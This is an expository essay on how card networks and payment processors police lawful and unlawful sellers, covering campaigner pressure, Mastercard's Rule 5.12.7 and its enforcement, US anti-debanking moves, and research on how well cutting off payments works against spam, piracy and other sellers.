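A campaign group can't revoke a licence or start an investigation, but it can publicise the connection between a product that people find offensive and a well-known brand. Campaigners often choose the card networks because newspapers are more interested in Visa than in an obscure processor, and because the networks can make everyone below them act. In 2025, for instance, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid sexual games after campaigners complained to payment companies.

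The company weighs a campaign much as it weighs a letter from an official, except that it fears losing customers instead of angering a regulator. The campaigners don't need to show that the seller has broken any law.

Publicity can also get an account reopened. In 2011 PayPal froze the account of Courage to Resist, a group raising money for Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked documents to WikiLeaks. The group could not persuade PayPal's staff to lift the freeze, but PayPal reversed its decision soon after the press took an interest. Rainey Reitman, who worked on the campaign, tells the story in her 2026 book, *Transaction Denied*. She concluded that no law had required the freeze, since complaints on Twitter would not have changed a legal duty.

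Reitman considers such refusals censorship, whoever is behind them. She describes "financial censorship" as banks and payment companies limiting or closing the accounts of controversial or marginalised speakers who have broken no law. She calls the objection that only governments can censor "pedantic and unhelpful". A publisher who can't take cards loses the same income whether a senator or a campaign group pressed for the refusal, and people can't easily live without payment services.

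Bambauer's definition leads to the opposite answer because it requires government involvement. Campaigners who ask Visa to drop a seller are speaking, and Visa is choosing its customers. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected black residents of Mississippi who peacefully boycotted white-owned shops to demand equal treatment. A law against pressing companies to cut ties with other businesses would itself restrict speech.

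Campaigners who persuade one processor to drop a seller are using ordinary persuasion if the seller can find another processor. If they persuade both big card networks, the seller is in much the same position as if the state had banned it from taking cards, without a vote or hearing first. A court can't reasonably silence the campaigners, so any remedy has to apply to the payment companies, for example through a duty to serve lawful customers.

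### Pressure to keep customers

Since 2025, the American government has been pressing financial companies not to drop customers. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which accused financial institutions of restricting services because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The order also alleged that some had taken part in government-directed surveillance of people on the political right after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

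Trump's executive order on debanking required federal bank regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance and examination manuals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The regulators also had to look for past or current policies that encouraged "politicized or unlawful debanking" and respond with measures such as fines, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*.

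On 26 March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, and the FTC published the letters. None of the four companies is a bank, and Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, regard the letters as a meaningful expansion of the government's campaign.

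FTC chairman Ferguson argues that a company may deceive customers if it closes accounts in ways that its terms of service don't lead them to expect. It may also treat them unfairly if it causes substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In his letter to PayPal, he argued that customers can't easily avoid the harm because PayPal is so dominant and other firms behave in the same way (FTC, 2026). Parallel refusals would therefore help the government's case here, although they are not enough to prove a conspiracy under antitrust law.

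Companies can avoid the deception argument more easily than the unfairness argument. A processor could rewrite its terms to say that it may close any account for any reason, and customers would then have less basis for expecting otherwise. The unfairness argument would still apply, but a company could reply that its freedom to refuse doubtful sellers protects buyers from fraud.

The letter to Visa went further. Ferguson told the company not to "countenance" unlawful debanking by the banks in its network, and warned that helping other institutions do it could lead to an investigation. This is another example of proxy enforcement, since the FTC has limited authority over banks and so asked a card network to watch them.

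Some of these measures protect customers, while others may only redirect the same pressure. Removing reputational risk from the manuals takes away a tool that officials could use against any unpopular customer, including those a later administration might dislike. Ferguson's letters look more like jawboning, because he had power over the four companies and told them what he expected, mentioning an investigation but issuing no order they could appeal. Unlike a private call to Visa, though, the letters are public and cite a statute, and in them Ferguson asks companies to serve speakers rather than silence them.

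A stronger worry is that the protection will be selective. Ferguson's examples in the two letters mostly involve people and causes associated with the right, including critics of Covid lockdowns and Trump, whose accounts JPMorgan had closed. A company that mainly wants to avoid trouble could keep the customers this administration cares about and treat everyone else as before. The letters would protect customers more generally if the FTC also acted for, say, a left-wing group or a seller of lawful erotica.

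Banks have strongly denied the accusations of illegal debanking, according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*, but the pressure has continued. PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, said some of the largest American banks had let political concerns influence whom they served.

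### Reitman's proposals and the replies

Reitman's cases come from across politics and include gun-rights advocates, Muslim business owners, journalists, cannabis campaigners and writers of erotica. In one, Venmo blocked a $14 payment from a New York councilwoman who was repaying a friend for lunch. Her note named the restaurant, Al Aqsa, and a foundation with a similar name was under American sanctions. Nobody had set out to silence her, but Reitman argues that heavy fines for missing a sanctioned name lead companies to block many innocent people.

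She wants Congress to forbid financial companies from refusing customers for exercising their First Amendment rights, and to require companies to explain account closures and allow appeals. She would also free payment companies from liability for what their customers do. These proposals resemble the traditional rules for telephone companies, which combine immunity with a duty to serve. Unlike the FTC's letters, a statute would give every excluded customer the same rights, whichever party was in power.

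The reviewer for Reason, a libertarian magazine, finds the immunity proposal intriguing but does not endorse a ban on refusals. The reviewer argues that private companies may generally choose their customers, and that the state causes much of the problem through its own rules and pressure. The reviewer would rather have the government demand less of financial companies and make it easier for new ones to compete. That might help a seller whose processor is worried about regulators. It would do less for a seller barred by both Visa and Mastercard, because a rival card network would be hard to build even with lighter regulation.

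Reitman warns that if Visa can be liable over Pornhub, card companies will have to police every website that takes payments. That risk is real if a company can be liable just for processing payments, but smaller if the plaintiffs must prove their allegation of special treatment. Blanket immunity would end their case even if they could prove that allegation.

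## How one card-network rule reaches millions of sellers

Mastercard has no contract with the comics publisher, so it can't order the publisher to withdraw a book. But it can fine the publisher's acquirer $200,000, and it dictates much of what the contracts further down the chain must say. So campaigners or officials who persuade a network to object to something don't have to find the sellers one by one.

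### Rule 5.12.7

Rule 5.12.7 in the rulebook that Mastercard (2026) issued on 2 June is the rule that matters most for lawful but offensive material. It forbids any sale that is illegal or that Mastercard, in its "sole discretion", thinks may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks.

A sale counts as illegal if it breaks a law that applies to the seller, the buyer, either of their banks or Mastercard. The rule's goodwill part covers products that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value". Mastercard's examples include images of non-consensual sex, bestiality and the unauthorised synthetic likeness of a real person. That part also covers anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell under its name.

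The standard in Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 resembles the American legal test for obscenity, which the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* (1973). But the legal test also protects work with serious literary, political or scientific value, and a court applies it after hearing both sides, whereas Mastercard decides what violates its rule.

### From the network to the publisher

Each company in the chain promises the one above it that those below will behave. The table shows the main terms in Mastercard's rules.

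| Company | Contract | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | Must write the ban on illegal and brand-damaging sales into its sellers' agreements | Must watch every seller continuously | Fines, an audit at its own expense, or loss of its licence |
| Payment facilitator | Signs up sellers as the acquirer's agent, and must let the acquirer or Mastercard end any seller's agreement | Must watch every seller it signs up | Mastercard can deregister it, which ends all its sellers' agreements |
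| Platform | Must have a contract with each outside seller and accept liability for what those sellers do | Must check regularly that all sales are legal and "ethical" | Can lose card payments for the whole site |
| Publisher | Accepts the platform's terms | Must know what it is selling | Can lose its listing or its shop |

The rule on platforms uses the word "ethical" without defining it. To be safe, a platform has to guess how its facilitator will interpret the word, and the facilitator has to guess how the acquirer will.

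A seller with more than $10 million a year in Mastercard sales normally needs its own agreement with an acquirer. A facilitator can keep such a seller if it and the acquirer meet several conditions. For example, the facilitator must use a monitoring service to check its online sellers for breaches of Rule 5.12.7, and the acquirer must review at least 5 percent of the facilitator's new sellers each month.

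Visa's rules also hold acquirers responsible for overseeing sellers and agents and for any losses they incur, according to Visa's guide to acceptance risk. Sellers can't read all of those rules, because Visa leaves proprietary information and some security details out of the public edition.

### Category codes and registration

A card network can see a seller's merchant category code, such as 7995 for betting, but not the content of what it sells. The acquirer must make sure that each seller uses the code for its main business, and Mastercard settles any dispute over the code. A few activities must carry their own code even when they are a sideline, so a hotel that takes bets can't code the bets as hotel bills.

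Blocking payments by code is cheap but crude, because the code describes the shop and gives no information about the book.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) also requires acquirers to register online sellers in some categories, including adult content, gambling, prescription drugs, tobacco and cryptocurrency. For each seller, the acquirer must describe what it sells, list its websites and pay $500 a year. That fee equals the acquirer's yearly profit from the small seller in the earlier example. Mastercard can fine an acquirer up to $10,000 for failing to register a seller. If the acquirer ignores a warning, it can face further fines that rise to $25,000 a month.

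Besides paying the fee, registered adult sites that accept user uploads must verify each uploader's age and identity, review everything before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. They must also require uploaders to keep written consent from every person shown. Mastercard plainly had filmed pornography in mind, where these checks can protect real people. Drawn characters have no age to verify, but a site that sells adult comics would still have to review every upload.

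Mastercard permits adult content from registered sellers. Meeting this requirement is hardest for a general store where a small share of the stock is sexual. The store's payment facilitator also needs special approval from Mastercard to handle registered categories, and may not think the extra business is worth it.

### Fines on acquirers

Mastercard enforces Rule 5.12.7 through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM) programme. An investigation can start with a tip from the police, a copyright owner, a trade group, a cardholder or any other "stakeholder", so a campaign group can start one by complaining. If Mastercard identifies a violation, it notifies the acquirer, which usually has five business days to answer, or two if the case came from a government body.

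The fine can be $200,000 for each seller involved. If the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before the notice, Mastercard can charge $2,500 a day instead, which comes to the same amount on the eightieth day. Mastercard may reduce the fine for acquirers that act quickly or that hire an approved company to monitor their sellers' websites, including the members-only pages. These are the amounts left after the standard reductions:

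| What happens | Acquirer with approved monitoring | Acquirer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer ends the sales before Mastercard finds them | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard finds them, and they stop within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| They continue for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

An acquirer with approved monitoring saves $150,000 by stopping the sales within two business days. That is about 33 times the $4,600 a year that the firms on the seller's side would earn from a publisher with $1 million in card sales. Two days is enough time to take down a book, but probably not to have a lawyer read it and argue with Mastercard. Stopping sales quickly is right when the material shows a real child or a real assault, but the acquirer gets the same discount when the only question is taste.

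An acquirer that disagrees with a fine has 30 days to ask Mastercard's chief franchise officer to review it. Mastercard may charge the acquirer $500, and the officer can decline to act. Only companies that Mastercard licenses can use this procedure, so the publisher and the platform can't, even though the decision may cost them more than it costs the acquirer.

### The MATCH list

A seller that loses its acquirer may also be listed in MATCH, Mastercard's shared database of terminated sellers. Mastercard requires acquirers to search it before they sign a seller and to add any seller they drop for one of 11 listed reasons. Mastercard can also add entries, as can approved processors and facilitators.

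The reasons include fraud, data breaches, insolvency and "violation of standards", which covers breaches of Rule 5.12.7. An acquirer needs only "reason to believe" that one of them applies, and must make the entry within five days of deciding to end the contract.

Some of the reasons have numerical thresholds that protect small sellers, but "violation of standards" has none. A listing for excessive chargebacks requires a rate above 1.5 percent, measured over three months, and at least $5,000 in disputed sales. For a publisher whose boxed sets cost $100, that means at least 50 disputes.

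An entry lasts five years and can name up to five owners. A search compares names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses, and also finds names that sound alike. The publisher's owner could therefore start a new company and still appear in the next acquirer's search.

A seller can get off the list before the five years are up in two main ways. The acquirer can tell Mastercard that it made the entry by mistake, or a seller listed for poor data security can prove that it has fixed the problem. A publisher that has withdrawn the offending book has no equivalent route. It can ask the acquirer for the reason code and request removal, and the acquirer must answer within 30 days but can refuse. Good evidence sometimes gets a seller removed. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a seller that was listed for excessive chargebacks even though its figures were below Mastercard's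 threshold, and that was removed once somebody supplied the data.

Mastercard tells acquirers that they may sign a seller listed on MATCH, so the list is not formally a blacklist. But an acquirer that signs one has been warned, and will find it harder to persuade Mastercard that a later violation was a surprise.

### Why the rule gets broader on the way down

Suppose a platform sells 1,000 comics that it labels as adult, and Mastercard would object to 10 of them if it read them all. The acquirer doesn't know which 10, so it tells the facilitator to remove anything that involves sexual violence or incest, which covers 60. The facilitator can't easily tell from a listing what happens in a story, so it bars all explicit sex, which covers 600. The platform has two days to comply and no reliable record of which comics are explicit, so it hides all 1,000.

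These numbers are invented, but the incentives come from the rules. An acquirer risks a $200,000 fine if it interprets Rule 5.12.7 too narrowly, but loses only a few fees if it interprets the rule too broadly. Acquirers' contracts commonly let them recover fines from the companies below them, which then face the same choice with less information. Mastercard has the sole right to interpret its rules, so nobody else can be confident that a book complies.

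Nothing in the chain reliably corrects the error. Mastercard doesn't see the 990 comics it would have allowed, and the publisher has no right to ask Mastercard about them. A seller can't apply for a variance, Mastercard's term for permission to depart from a rule. The acquirer can, but it has little reason to do so for a small customer.

Competition can also limit how far the rule broadens, since a specialist processor can register adult sellers properly and charge them more. A large platform can afford to examine its stock closely, so it can remove less of it. Small, general stores that rely on a mainstream facilitator are therefore likely to face the broadest version of the rule.

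### Steam and itch.io

In spring 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, objected to *No Mercy*, a game with themes of rape and incest. The game's developer withdrew it in April from Steam, the largest store for computer games. On 11 July the group published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving Steam, the much smaller store itch.io, and similar sites that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. The group said it had approached the payment companies because Steam had ignored its complaints for months.

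Around 16 July, Valve, the American company that owns Steam, changed its rules for developers to ban content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It mentioned "certain kinds of adult only content" but didn't say which kinds. It removed many games, a large number of them about incest. Valve explained that losing a payment method would stop customers from buying everything else on Steam.

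On 24 July itch.io, a much smaller store for independent games, announced that it had hidden all its adult content from search and browsing pages. The press reported that this affected more than 20,000 works. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the company had to act urgently to protect payments for the whole site. A week later it began restoring the free works, which needed no payment company.

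The companies gave different accounts of who was responsible:

- **Mastercard** said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases.
- **Valve** replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with processors and their acquiring banks. Valve had told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal. It said they rejected this and cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.
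- **Visa** said it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases, but required extra safeguards from banks whose sellers carried a higher risk of illegal activity.
- **Itch.io** said its processor, Stripe, had blamed its banking partners for its inability to support sexually explicit content. By this account, Stripe acknowledged that the card networks generally allow such content from registered sellers.

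Collective Shout claimed the outcome as a success but said it objected to games about sexual violence and abuse, a much narrower category than what itch.io hid.

Most of these statements can be true at once. A processor could have cited Mastercard's rule even if Mastercard never looked at any of the games, and Stripe's banks may have had a stricter policy than the networks. The main disagreement is over what Mastercard told the processors and acquirers. A general reminder of the rules would fit Mastercard's account, but a BRAM notice about particular games would be hard to reconcile with it. None of the four statements mentions such a notice.

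The timing also makes it hard to credit the open letter alone. Valve said PayPal had told it in early July, before the letter came out, that one of PayPal's acquiring banks was ending Steam payments in certain currencies, although Collective Shout had been campaigning for months by then.

The difference between the two stores fits their incentives. Valve had the means to pick out individual games, while itch.io had a small staff and a huge catalogue that anybody could add to. Paying a reviewer $30 an hour to spend 20 minutes on each of 20,000 works would cost $200,000, as much as the largest standard fine for one seller, and the review would take far longer than two days.

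### Private regulators across borders

Natasha Tusikov, a criminologist at York University in Toronto, treats companies like these as regulators. In *Chokepoints* (2016) she studied informal agreements, including the 2011 one on counterfeits, under which large internet and payment companies police sellers without a court order. She argues that the companies' power comes from their size and their contracts. A company whose terms let it drop almost any user can enforce one standard in many countries, which no national regulator can do.

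Rule 5.12.7 includes the law that applies to Mastercard itself, so a comic that is legal for a Japanese publisher and a Canadian buyer could still break the rule if American law forbids the sale. The rule's goodwill clause doesn't depend on any country's law, so an Australian campaign could change what an American store sold to customers in Europe without a decision by any of those countries' governments.

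Tusikov also emphasises the role of states. In her cases, American and European officials pressed companies into agreements that benefited trademark owners, so private regulation extended government power rather than replacing it. The Steam case fits this part of her account less well, since no official is known to have asked for the removals, and campaigners used an existing system of contracts.

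Her theory explains how far a network's rule can reach better than what happens once a platform has to apply it. A regulator normally decides what to prohibit, but it seems that nobody at Mastercard, Visa or Collective Shout decided that itch.io should hide all its adult works.

### The networks' reply

Mastercard says it bars illegal transactions and leaves lawful ones to acquirers, a defence it repeated in a 2026 dispute over vapes. That May, it had reminded acquirers that American shops may not sell vaping products without the required federal authorisation, and warned that it would investigate violations under BRAM. In a letter of 27 July, its general counsel wrote that "we allow lawful purchases on our network" and that Mastercard had not asked any acquirer to change its dealings with lawful sellers (Hall, 2026).

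This argument has some merit. Adult sites that register can accept Mastercard, and acquirers choose their own customers. A legal standard is more predictable than a moral one, and a network that handles billions of payments can't be expected to review games.

The second half of Rule 5.12.7, which is still in the June 2026 edition, allows Mastercard to forbid even a lawful sale because the product is offensive. If Valve's account is accurate, the processors rejected an offer to use legality, the standard Mastercard says it applies, and cited Mastercard's own rule as the reason.

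Acquirers are also less free to decide than claimed. One that keeps processing payments for a lawful but offensive game risks a fine of up to $200,000, depending on how Mastercard uses its discretion. Mastercard may never have intended to fine anyone over Steam, but the processors couldn't know that.

Mastercard could make its statement accurate by limiting the rule to illegal sales. It would then have to process payments for some material that most people would want it to refuse, such as fake sexual images of real people in places where they are still legal. A narrower change would keep the listed examples but remove the power to ban anything else. Mastercard could also tell acquirers in advance whether a product is acceptable, but it would then have to evaluate games, which it says it doesn't do.

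The vape dispute suggests that even a standard based only on legality can lead acquirers to drop lawful sellers. Whether a vape is lawful depends on federal authorisation and state law, and an acquirer that serves thousands of convenience stores can't easily check every product they sell. Hall's denial implies that the people she was answering feared for lawful sellers. She also announced that Mastercard would temporarily stop imposing fines to give acquirers more time to comply. An acquirer that expects the fines to return still has a reason to drop the shops it is unsure about.

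## How well cutting off payments works

An acquirer that drops a vape shop stops it from taking cards, but the shop may still sell vapes for cash or find another bank. How much sales fall depends on how easily the shop can manage without that acquirer. The most detailed evidence on such questions comes from computer scientists who bought goods advertised in junk email between 2010 and 2012 and traced where the money went.

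### Following the money behind spam

By 2010, the people who sent spam rarely sold anything themselves. They earned a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale, from an affiliate program, which supplied the online shop and arranged the card payments and delivery. One email advertising Viagra linked to a site with a Russian domain name and a server in Brazil. The payment page ran from Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India.

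In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined which of these suppliers a spam business would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites and grouped those with matching pages, which let them identify 45 affiliate programs selling medicines and herbal pills, fake luxury goods or pirated software.

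Researchers tried to buy from each major program advertised by spam, using a different prepaid Visa card for every order. The card issuer gave them the payment records, which identified each seller's bank. Of 120 attempted orders, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The 76 authorised orders went through 13 acquiring banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam.

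The 95 percent figure is partly an estimate. The programs used about 69,000 domain names, too many to buy from, so the researchers assumed that every site in a program used the same bank. Their orders supported this with only two exceptions. The figure also reflects advertising rather than sales, so a program that sent a lot of spam counts heavily even if few people bought its pills.

### Replacement cost

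The spam businesses also relied on a small number of domain registrars and web hosts, but their banks were harder to replace, as these figures from Levchenko and colleagues show.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40 percent of the domains | Less than $1 if bought in bulk, from any of about 900 accredited registrars |
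| Web hosting | Sites at 100 internet addresses received more than 80 percent of the spam links | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of companies |
| Card payments | Three banks served more than 95 percent of the advertised goods | Several days or weeks of checks, at one of the few banks willing to take the business |

Closing those 100 internet addresses would have interrupted most of the spam trade, but perhaps only for an afternoon. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judge an intervention by how much the seller must spend to replace what it lost, plus the income it misses in the meantime. By this measure, a supplier with a large market share is a weak chokepoint if its customers can switch cheaply, and a fairly small bank can be a strong one if no other bank will take its customers.

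The effect of cutting off payments depends on how quickly the enforcer closes accounts and how quickly the seller replaces them. If an enforcer takes 30 days to find and close a seller's merchant account, and the seller takes 14 days to open another, the seller can take cards for 30 days out of every 44, or 68 percent of the time. If the enforcer needs only 3 days, the seller can take cards for 3 days out of every 17, or 18 percent of the time. But if the seller can replace a web host in an hour, getting each host shut off after 3 days still leaves the site running about 99 percent of the time.

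This is why Levchenko and colleagues suggested acting through American issuers instead of waiting for foreign acquirers to drop their customers. The issuers would refuse online payments in certain business categories to any bank listed as serving spammers. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list, probably faster than a seller could find a new bank. Like other blocking by category, this would also stop an honest online pharmacy that used the same bank in Latvia.

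The researchers kept ordering for another four months, during which many programs changed banks, but they found only one bank they had not already seen. This supports the claim that sellers had few alternatives, although hardly anybody was systematically closing accounts yet, so most programs had little reason to look for other banks.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In November 2011, brand owners began complaining to the card networks about particular merchant accounts, which provided a natural test of cutting off payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 medicine programs and 15 software programs for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the targeted account disappeared within 30 days.

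The researchers then looked at what happened to their next order from the same program. The table covers 233 accounts that stopped being used, including 185 that had received no complaint and had presumably closed for other reasons.

| Next order from the program | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
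| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to leave its bank, but most sellers found another one. Medicine orders were no more likely to stop going through after a complaint than after an ordinary closure. Software orders were about twice as likely to, though that result is based on 6 accounts out of 16.

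The table probably understates the damage to software sellers because it counts accounts rather than programs. A program that lost three accounts before giving up would appear twice as having moved and only once as having stopped. McCoy and colleagues also read the sellers' announcements. One program told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon after, a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the pirated-software programs had closed.

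One software company had caused most of this by pursuing every program and then every new account that a program opened. A bank that took on one of these programs could expect a complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky sellers had no reason to do so. The drug companies' complaints were less thorough, and the medicine programs were larger, more profitable and better organised.

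Even the sellers that moved paid heavily. A low-risk shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale in card fees, while a high-risk one might pay 10 percent or more. The processor also commonly withholds 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover chargebacks and fines, and the seller can lose all of that money if the account closes over a complaint. McCoy and colleagues say these losses often exceeded $1 million.

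A hypothetical pharmacy sells $10,000 worth of pills a day and keeps 15 percent as profit. If its processor holds back a tenth of sales for 180 days, the pharmacy has $180,000 at stake, equal to 120 days of profit. Two weeks without card payments would cost it another $21,000 in lost profit.

Fines added to the pressure on pharmacy programs. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a cybercrime news site, quotes a program's manager complaining that from November 2011 Visa imposed fines of $25,000 for every domain selling brands such as Viagra. In a comment on the article, Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, put these programs' profits at 10 to 20 percent of sales. At those margins, a single fine would wipe out the profit on $125,000 to $250,000 of sales.

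### How sellers evade exclusion

Some sellers avoided complaints by changing their stock. Two sellers of pirated software dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling other companies'. Their banks continued to serve them because only a brand's owner could complain about that brand. Several pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil citrate, the same drug under its generic name, which fewer American customers would recognise.

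Other sellers tried to protect their accounts by screening out the test purchases that brand owners use to trace a site's bank. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned buyers before processing an order, and some demanded a copy of a driving licence. Real customers disliked these checks. One advertiser said his sales to new customers had fallen to zero, and another said only about a tenth of his orders were going through. A program could also limit itself to existing customers, but an earlier study had found repeat orders made up only about 30 percent of sales.

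**Disguising the sale** lets a seller keep taking cards from everyone. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of the pharmacy payments in the study carried the correct category code. Then Visa classified the pharmacy codes as high risk, and by the last two months of the study close to 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. Blocking by category therefore works best before sellers have a reason to lie about it. The proposal to block payments at American issuers would have faced this problem.

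A more elaborate disguise is transaction laundering, in which a seller runs its payments through another business's merchant account. McCoy and colleagues found one program that sold software taking payments through a car-hire company in Spain, and two pharmacy programs using the account of an online wallet service. These arrangements are fragile because they break the networks' rules whatever is being sold. A bank that discovers one often closes the account at once, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

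**Complicit payment facilitators** sell this kind of disguise as a service. McCoy (2016), in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes firms that process cards for counterfeit shops and try to reject investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. To do this, they use ordinary anti-fraud software and share blacklists of suspected investigators with one another. A shop that uses such a firm doesn't have to find a bank itself, but it depends on a middleman who knows it has few alternatives. According to *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, an article in the payments trade publication Nilson Report, small processors have often tolerated sellers with many chargebacks in return for much higher fees.

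In a later study of counterfeit shops, McCoy and three other researchers found that sellers quickly acted to evade their test purchases. "Anything you try - they adapt to", he said, according to Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

**Changing the payment method** avoids the card networks but loses customers. Spam sellers tried cash on delivery, Western Union, bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin. Savage said that sales fell about tenfold when a program lost card payments, because American buyers would not use unfamiliar methods. He said the exception was buyers who badly wanted a product, such as the opioid oxycodone.

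The effect is clearest in the records of vDOS, a service that charged customers to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) uses a database leaked by a hacker to compare the service's business before and after a payment cut-off. vDOS had taken in more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. In 2015, researchers at New York University posed as customers to find the PayPal accounts of vDOS and similar services, and PayPal began closing them and seizing their balances.

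According to KrebsOnSecurity's (2017) report on the database, monthly PayPal income had fallen by August 2015 by $12,458, or 44 percent, from its average over the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. The service then tried other card processors, but most soon dropped it, and income from them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June. Total revenue fell from a peak of more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000, and attacks fell by about 40 percent.

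That is a substantial reduction, but vDOS had very low costs and could stay profitable on half its revenue. A pharmacy with a 15 percent margin might not have survived the same loss. The service closed only after Israeli police arrested its alleged owners in September 2016. The database also can't show how many of the missing attackers hired a competitor instead of giving up, although PayPal was closing competitors' accounts too.

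### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The spam studies describe the market as it was about 15 years ago. Since then, card networks have raised their fines and acquirers have bought software that scans sellers' websites, but opening an online shop has also become easier. Together, these changes could have made cutting off payments more or less effective than the studies found.

Recent sources agree that dishonest sellers still get merchant accounts, but they are much less clear about how many do. Recorded Future, a security company, warns in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* that merchant accounts are becoming an entry point for a surge in scams against shoppers. The Nilson Report article says the problem of fraudulent merchants has worsened in recent years. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how acquirers check new sellers, gives transaction laundering as one example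 of what they can miss, but explicitly makes no claim about how common any of its examples is.

Public estimates of the share of card payments that sellers disguise are hard to find, as are recent studies that follow sellers after their accounts close. The British security think tank RUSI (2019) had already said that nobody had examined how well online marketplaces' defences against financial crime worked, and it recommended that Britain's financial regulator consider reviewing how well financial institutions detect transaction laundering. Disguised payments are difficult to count because a successful launderer looks like an honest shop in the bank's records.

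### Abuse images, drugs, gambling and music

MacCarthy, the former Visa executive, gives results for several other kinds of seller. His figures warrant some caution because many come from the payment companies' own testimony to Congress, and he uses them to argue that new laws are mostly unnecessary.

His strongest case is child sexual abuse material. From 2002 Visa paid a firm to search the web for sites that sold it and appeared to take Visa cards. By August 2006 the firm was examining more than 11 million sites a day. That month it found two that did accept Visa, bringing the year's total to nine, and Visa expelled them all. The head of an American child-protection charity told Congress that sellers were steering buyers towards other payment methods. The searches suggest that Visa had nearly ended open sales on its own cards, but they do not show how much of the trade had moved elsewhere,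 and they did not cover people who exchanged the material without charge.

Drug sales also fell, though the measure is less direct. Researchers at Columbia University found 581 websites advertising or selling controlled prescription drugs in early 2007 and 365 a year later, a drop of 37 percent. They thought action by government agencies and payment companies might explain the drop. When the payment companies tested 45 sites that claimed to accept their cards or services, only four tried to take a payment. A card logo on a website is therefore poor evidence that the seller can take cards, and counting sites that display one would exaggerate how often the networks fail to cut sellers off.

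For gambling, MacCarthy cites the $7.6 billion that British online gambling companies lost in market value soon after Congress passed its 2006 act. The loss reflects what investors expected rather than how much less Americans bet. Savage later observed that determined gamblers could still find ways to pay, but the sites had lost their casual American customers.

Card networks also had to keep working to make the gambling block effective. A casino could describe itself as a T-shirt shop, so Visa and Mastercard staff placed test bets by hand, traced the code on each payment and told the acquirer if the code was wrong. MacCarthy thought casinos would go back to false codes as soon as the testing stopped.

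The block also stopped lawful bets. An American visiting a country where online betting was legal could not use an American card to bet. Horse racing was a harder case because a federal statute appeared to allow online bets between states that permitted them, but the Justice Department considered such bets illegal. Regulators left the decision to the payment companies. MacCarthy thinks travellers' bets were probably few, but he does not estimate how many lawful bets the system stopped in total.

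AllofMP3, the Russian music site, is the best-documented case of a refusal to process payments that a court later overturned. Visa cut off the site only after the record industry complained in 2005 and outside lawyers concluded that the site was breaking Russian law. By May 2007, about eight months after Visa payments stopped, the site had fallen out of the world's 2,000 most popular, according to the record industry. The loss of Visa payments may not explain the whole decline, because a Danish court had also ordered an internet provider to block the site.

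A Moscow court later ruled against Visa's ban because no Russian court had found that AllofMP3's sister site infringed anybody's rights. Visa then let the site's Russian bank process payments from customers in Russia but not from those abroad. Visa had investigated carefully and taken legal advice, but it still acted on a view of Russian law that the Moscow court did not share.

### Whether the results apply to lawful sellers

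Much of this evidence concerns sellers who were willing to lie. Lawful publishers, charities and individuals differ from those sellers, and some of the differences make exclusion more effective against them.

Honest sellers have as much trouble as dishonest ones finding a new bank, and they have fewer ways to manage without a bank. Spam pharmacies could easily change names because their customers came through advertisements and had no loyalty to the shop. One, 33Drugs, kept accounts at several banks so that losing one would not stop its sales. The comics publisher's readers, however, look for it by name, and its owner would appear on the MATCH list under that name. The publisher could disguise its sales as a car-hire company's, but it would then be breaking the networks' rules even if its comics did not.

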